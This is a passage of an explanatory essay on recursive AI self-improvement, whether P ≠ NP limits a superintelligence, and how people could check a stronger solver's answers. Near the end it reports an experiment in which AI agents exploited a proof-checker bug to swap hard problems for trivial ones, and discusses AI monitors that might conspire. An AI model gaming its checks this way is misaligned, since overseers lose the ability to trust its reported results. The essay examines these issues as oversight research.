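A bottleneck can turn acceleration into slowdown. If r is 3 but AI can't speed up a tenth of the original work, such as waiting for experiments, Amdahl's law implies that research can never go more than ten times as fast. The steps then take 12, 9.6, 9.6, 12.8, 21 and 40 months. Someone who observed only the first two might expect the acceleration to continue. The philosopher David Chalmers supported the idea of an intelligence explosion with the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability made a huge difference to what he could design. Thorstad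 similarly objects that a single case from the early days of computing can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement.

### Why complexity theory doesn't supply r

To calculate r from complexity theory, we would need a formal problem such as "design a system of level k" and a proof of how its difficulty grows with k. No such problem exists, because nobody has defined intelligence in a way that could serve as its input size. We also can't infer from NP-hardness how much the answers help the next round of research. With hardware a thousand times faster, Held–Karp can handle about nine more cities, but whether those help design the next computer depends on what the designers need.

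Even an answer to P versus NP would not determine r. If P = NP, AI research might still be limited by the time it takes to build chip factories and run experiments. If P ≠ NP, researchers could still find better training methods quickly, because those methods only have to work on real data, not on every possible instance.

Other ways of estimating r rely on historical data, which can be misleading. Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, expressed the rate of improvement as the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one unit of progress. He considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, producing an explosion that reaches infinity in a finite time, and argued that steady doublings from roughly constant effort would imply such a fall. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law wasn't constant, and that a 33-million-fold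 increase in transistors since 1972 has not made computers 33 million times more intelligent.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

AI developers report that their systems do a rapidly growing share of AI research. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and according to Help Net Security,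 over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Similarly, a study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of releases by only 30 percent.

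Independent tests of AI agents on whole research projects are still rare. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

Overall progress also looks steady. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that the best score on its index of capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The companies' spending on computing grew rapidly over the same period, so AI's contribution to research can't have been the only thing keeping progress going. (How steady it looks depends partly on how the index is scaled.)

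Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Both can be right, because a loop can speed up research without sustaining itself. In the model, r = 1.5 is too low for progress to accelerate, but it still cuts the time for ten levels from about a thousand years to fifty.

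## Would P ≠ NP keep a superintelligence from far outperforming people?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence could not solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Some people infer that no AI system could gain much advantage over humans, however intelligent it became. A similar dispute took place in the early 1970s, when the theory of NP-completeness was a year or two old.

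### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of AI research at British universities, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. His report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), which the council published in 1973, was bleak. He presented it as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. He approved of practical automation and computer models of the nervous system, but he thought the work meant to link the two, which he called building robots, had mostly failed. He gave combinatorial explosion as a general reason. The number of ways to combine the items in a program's store of knowledge grows explosively as the store grows, so programs that did well on small puzzles failed on realistic problems unless people supplied detailed rules for each subject. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*,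 he expected researchers to abandon this part of the field within 25 years. After the report, the British government stopped funding AI research at most universities.

John McCarthy, a founder of the field, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He conceded that some of them had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. He also argued that the method a problem requires depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

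Chess shows how both men's judgements have held up. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35⁸, or 2.3 trillion, ways to play the next eight moves. A method called alpha-beta pruning drops a line of play as soon as one reply makes it worse than an alternative already examined. The program still chooses the same move as it would after a full search, but in the best case it examines only about 2 × 35⁴, or 3 million, positions. The number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, but the program can look up to twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

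Lighthill was disappointed that chess programs played only like experienced amateurs. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that they would do better by 1978. But in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. McCarthy had expected master-level chess to require programs that understood "chess ideas", while Deep Blue relied mainly on examining about 200 million positions a second.

Lighthill was right that unguided general search would not scale up, and nobody has found a general method that avoids combinatorial explosion. His forecast for the field was wrong. He was disappointed that programs needed detailed knowledge of their subject, but later programs learned much of that knowledge from data.

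### The modern argument

The argument now usually starts from NP-hardness:

1. Most important tasks are NP-hard.
2. Solving large instances of an NP-hard task takes infeasibly long.
3. Intelligence can't change this, so even the most intelligent solver can handle only slightly larger instances than people can.
4. Handling slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.

Therefore a superintelligence would gain little over people.

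Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, comes close to endorsing all of this. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, objects that nobody can prove anything about what a superintelligence could do because "intelligence" has no technical definition, whereas hardness has one that applies to every possible program. He expects naturally occurring hard problems to limit any AI system just as they limit people. He also suggests that engineers could build further barriers out of such problems, as cryptographers do, though he doesn't claim to have worked out how. He doesn't say that the rewards of greater ability would be small. But he finds the limits reassuring, which requires something like the fourth premise, because an AI system could be subject to these limits and still be far more capable than people.

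Nathan Myhrvold, a former Microsoft chief technology officer, made a narrower claim. He wrote that because some mathematical problems will always be difficult for computers, people who can push back the boundary of such problems need not fear a lack of work, at least for now. He cited chess and Go as things AI had already achieved, and the generalised versions of both games are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. In 2026, AI systems also produced the claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the kind of mathematics he thought would keep people busy.

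People often make a weaker version of this argument online. They point out that packing a suitcase, seating wedding guests and scheduling a week of meetings with overlapping attendees are all NP-hard in general, and conclude that even a superintelligence would sometimes have to settle for less than the best answer. This is probably true, but it leaves open how much better than ours the superintelligence's answers would be.

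*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, is the most detailed reply to the strong version. Branwen was responding to Myhrvold and to Ramez Naam, who used the same reasoning to argue that self-improvement would slow down.

### Hard problems with easy instances

Adams's examples of hard problems include the knapsack problem. Suppose a traveller wants to pack the most valuable selection from 50 items within a limit of 23 kilograms. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible selections. But if the weights are whole numbers of grams, a computer can keep a table of B(t), the greatest value it can pack within a weight of t grams, for every t from 0 to 23,000. It considers the items one at a time. For an item of weight w and value v,

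new B(t) = the larger of old B(t) and old B(t − w) + v.

The second option applies only if w is at most t. After 50 items and about 1.15 million such steps, the table contains the exact answer. This doesn't contradict NP-hardness, because each extra digit in the weights makes the table ten times longer. The method becomes infeasible only when the weights have many digits, and nobody weighs socks that precisely. (Fitting the items' shapes into the suitcase is a different and harder problem.)

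A proven limit may apply to only one kind of method. Any method that sorts a million exam papers by comparing marks in pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the marks are whole numbers from 0 to 100, a sorter can put each paper on one of 101 piles, which takes a million steps and no comparisons.

People also avoid hard problems by changing them. Branwen's example is warehouse robots, which don't need to navigate as well as people if the owner puts barcodes on the floor. A traveller whose things don't all fit in one bag can take a second, and a manager who can't schedule every meeting in the week can make attendance optional for some people.

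*10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from such considerations that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. Knowing that a problem is NP-hard is some evidence that large instances will be difficult, just as knowing that sorting takes about n log n steps is evidence that it will be easy. A complexity theorist who debated Branwen online accepted his points about worst cases and unproven assumptions, but thought that many natural tasks are hard in practice as well as in theory, such as scheduling an airline's flights for the greatest revenue, proving theorems and finding bugs in programs. He added that problems in cryptography are, if anything, easier than many natural ones, because they have to be easy for whoever holds the key. He expected AI systems to do better than people on all these tasks, but to remain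 far from the optimum.

### How much room there is above human performance

How much a superintelligence could outperform people depends on how far people's answers are from the best one, not on how hard the best one is to find.

No solver could shorten Helsgaun's first tour of the 81,998 Korean bars, for example, by more than 0.1 percent. A superintelligence would gain little here because people with computers already do nearly as well as possible. There is more room for improvement on problems where the known heuristics give poor answers. So if the important tasks really are as hard as the argument assumes, people are probably further from the best answers, and a better solver might gain more. Usually, nobody knows how much of that gap any feasible method could close.

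Even a small improvement can be worth a lot. Suppose a delivery company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million, including $50 million for transport. If better routes cut transport costs by 2 percent, the company saves $1 million and its profit rises by a third.

Small advantages can also compound. If a research project has ten stages and an AI system is 10 percent more productive than people at each, and the effects multiply, its output is about 2.6 times as great (1.1¹⁰). An investor who earns 8 percent a year instead of 7 has 59 percent more money after 50 years. Advantages don't always compound, because competitors copy good methods and large investors' own trades move prices against them. But small advantages often do grow large, and the argument works only if they stay small.

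Branwen also compares humans with other animals. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Each added neuron probably improved problem-solving ability less than the one before, yet humans have transformed the planet. The comparison is suggestive, but accumulated knowledge also accounts for a large part of the difference, since people with much the same brains lived for many thousands of years without writing or science.

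### A thousand times more computing power

P ≠ NP would limit people as well as machines. Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, points out that robots wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time to defeat humanity. They would only need better heuristics than the imperfect ones people got from evolution. A shared limit doesn't by itself refute the argument that P ≠ NP would keep a superintelligence from far outperforming people, because the limit could hold both to nearly the same level. NP-hardness doesn't determine how large the gap between them would be.

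Suppose the work of a search doubles with each extra step it looks ahead. If people can search 30 steps ahead, a machine with 1,000 times as much computing power can search about 40, or 10 more, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Seeing ten steps further ahead can decide a contest. In a game of 100 moves, for example, each position might have a 2 percent chance of containing a trap that a player can see only by looking between 31 and 40 steps ahead. The machine sees these traps and its opponent doesn't. The chance that at least one comes up is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If one trap decides the game, the machine wins at least that often.

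A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, so a program that examines every move must do about 250 times as much work for each additional move it looks ahead. A thousandfold increase in computing power would let it look only 1.25 moves further. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016, used neural networks to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions. With a budget of 10¹² positions, a program that examines all 250 moves can look 5 moves ahead, while one that considers only the two most promising moves at each step can look 40 ahead. The selective program may discard the right move, so it isn't guaranteed to play perfectly. But intelligence can still help with an exponential search, because better judgement reduces the number of moves to consider at each step, and this can help far more than faster hardware.

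A consistent edge also adds up over many games. In 2016, by Branwen's figures, the best chess program had a rating 476 points above the highest that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, had ever reached. The standard rating formula gives it an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If no games were drawn, it would win a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time. (The figure is rough, because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents.)

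An AI system can beat every human at Go without solving the game, because its opponents can't play perfectly either. The complexity theorist in the debate with Branwen thought even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy might not be able to determine who wins from a random Go position under perfect play.

There are also contests where extra ability doesn't help. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against one.

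### Forecasts

A forecast for a chaotic system, such as the weather, benefits much less from computing power. Small errors in the initial data grow roughly exponentially. If the error doubles every d days, the forecast remains useful for about

d × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error) days.

Suppose we know a storm's position to within 1 kilometre, and the error in our forecast doubles every two days. If a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 1,000 kilometres, ours stays useful for about 20 days. Making the initial data 1,000 times as accurate adds about another 20 days.

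At best, a computer 1,000 times as powerful lets forecasters divide the atmosphere into a finer grid. It doesn't make the data 1,000 times as accurate. Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and requires time steps half as long, so it takes 16 times as much computation. With 1,000 times the computing power, the grid can therefore be about 5.6 times finer. If the grid spacing was the main source of error and the error falls in proportion to it, forecasts can reach about five days further ahead.

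To predict the storm a year ahead in this model, we would need to know its position to within about 10⁻⁴⁹ metres, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. The real atmosphere is probably even less predictable. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors on small scales grow faster than those on large ones, so forecasts may be limited to a few weeks however good the data are.

This limit comes from physics and imperfect measurement, so it would remain even if P equalled NP. It is a better reason than NP-hardness to doubt that a superintelligence could foresee everything. The complexity theorist suggested that the world's response to an AI system's political manoeuvres might be similarly unpredictable. That is plausible, although nobody has measured how fast errors grow in politics.

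Branwen answers with a remark, which the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. Control can make long forecasts unnecessary. If an error doubles every two days and someone corrects the course every week, the error grows only about elevenfold between corrections. But correcting the course requires some means of changing the system, and nobody can yet steer a storm, more than seventy years after von Neumann made his remark about the weather.

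Some can still outperform others in an unpredictable world. An energy trader who could forecast storms five days further ahead than competitors could get rich, even though the forecasts would be no help in planning next year's harvest. If neither side can foresee the result of a conflict, the side that reacts faster may still have the advantage.

### Google DeepMind's account of the limits

In June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, published *From AGI to ASI*, a report on how AI might progress beyond human level. The report counts a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

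They conclude that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. The limits they list include the speed of light, the energy that computation requires, the time that real experiments take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, imperfect measurements, and problems that no algorithm can solve. They also list complexity theory, but note that its limits often concern the worst case and that approximate methods often do well with far less computation. For example, a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, but it could play extremely well.

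Genewein and colleagues stress that we can't tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. To rule out a practical achievement, one would need to prove that a task is hard and also has no good approximate solution. Complexity theorists have proved some results like this. For example, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation to the shortest tour when distances are arbitrary. But this result also concerns only the worst case, and real road distances aren't arbitrary.

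Finding out how good an approximation can be may itself be infeasible. Genewein and colleagues give the example of data compression. Any program shorter than the shortest one that prints a given text exactly can print only something similar. In general, the only way to find out how similar is to run all the candidate programs. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect forecasts of AI capabilities to rely mainly on measurement, with theory in a supporting role.

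They also point out that more computing power alone does little against NP-hard problems, but that a superintelligence might not need to solve larger instances. Even if AI systems only reached human level, developers could run millions of copies, each working much faster than a person and sharing what it learned with the others. NP-hardness doesn't prevent this. It is an open question whether such a group would achieve far more than its members could individually, and the answer probably depends on how well the work can be divided among them.

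### Checking a stronger solver's answers

If a superintelligence found much better answers than people can, people would need a way to decide whether to trust those answers. For problems in NP, this can be easy. An ordinary laptop can check in well under a second that a tour of the 81,998 Korean bars takes no longer than a given time. It doesn't matter how the solver found the tour or whether the solver is honest.

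However, there is no known type of certificate that proves a tour is the *shortest* and stays short on every instance. People can still ask the solver to prove a lower bound on tour length, for example with cutting planes. If the bound is 99.9 kilometres and the solver's tour is 100 kilometres, no other tour can save more than 0.1 percent. But on some instances, a proof that closes the remaining gap may be far too long to check.

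A rival solver can also help check a claim that a tour is the shortest possible. If the claim is false, the rival can disprove it by producing a shorter tour. Failing to produce one proves little, because the rival may not be strong enough to find it or the two solvers may be cooperating.

In principle, there is a more powerful method. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that a weak checker can verify how many solutions a formula has by asking a much stronger solver a series of random questions. Consider again three on/off switches with the rules "switch 1 or switch 2" and "switch 2 or switch 3". Write a, b and c for the switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The product

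(a + b − ab)(b + c − bc)

is 1 if a setting obeys both rules and 0 otherwise. The solver claims that the products for all eight settings add up to 5.

1. The checker asks for the total as a formula in a, with b and c still running over 0 and 1. The solver answers a + 2. This gives 2 for a = 0 and 3 for a = 1, which add up to 5, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random number, say a = 7, for which the formula gives 9. It now asks for the total as a formula in b. The solver answers (7 − 6b)(1 + b), which gives 7 for b = 0 and 2 for b = 1. These add up to 9.
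3. The checker picks b = 3, which gives −44, and asks for a formula in c. The solver answers −11(3 − 2c), which gives −33 and −11. These add up to −44.
4. The checker picks c = 5, which gives 77. It then puts a = 7, b = 3 and c = 5 into the original product itself and also gets 77, so it accepts the claim.

If the solver had claimed a total of 4, its first formula would have had to be false. Two different straight lines agree at most at one point, so a randomly chosen a would almost certainly give a wrong value. The solver would then have to defend that value with another false formula, and so on until the checker calculated the product for itself. With n variables this takes n rounds, and the checker's work is polynomial.

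The same method can verify that a formula has no solutions, and therefore that no tour is shorter than a given length. But an honest solver has to add up exponentially many terms to answer the verifier's questions. A superintelligence that found a shortest tour by shortcuts might be unable to prove in this way that the tour is the shortest, so the method doesn't help with a tour of 81,998 bars.

### Claims that nobody can check formally

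Checking is easier than solving for problems in NP because of how NP is defined, but this isn't true of all problems. When a chess program recommends a move, for instance, a weaker player usually can't confirm that it is the best one, and can only follow the advice and see who wins.

Even when a formal check exists, it covers only what somebody thought to specify. A delivery route may pass the length check and still send a tall lorry towards a bridge that is too low for it. In software, an input that makes a program fail is a short proof of a flaw, but there is generally no equally short proof that a program has no flaws. A program written by a superintelligence might pass every test and still contain a weakness that nobody finds.

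Solvers can also exploit flaws in the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no way to stop the cheating. Using AI systems to monitor one another might therefore help, provided that they have a way to stop any cheating they find and don't conspire.

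Where no formal check exists, people can rely on a solver's record. A solver that gave bad advice one time in a hundred would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting 300 independent cases right in a row. So 300 straight successes are good evidence that a solver's failure rate is below 1 percent, but only on similar cases and only if it behaves the same way when more is at stake. Genewein and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem how to test general ability beyond the human level, where people can no longer supply the right answers.

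Plans for an economy or a new technology are especially hard to check, because their success depends on how people respond and the planners may not agree on what counts as success. Small trials and predictions that can be tested early provide some evidence, but they protect much less against a plan whose harm appears only after it is too late to reverse.
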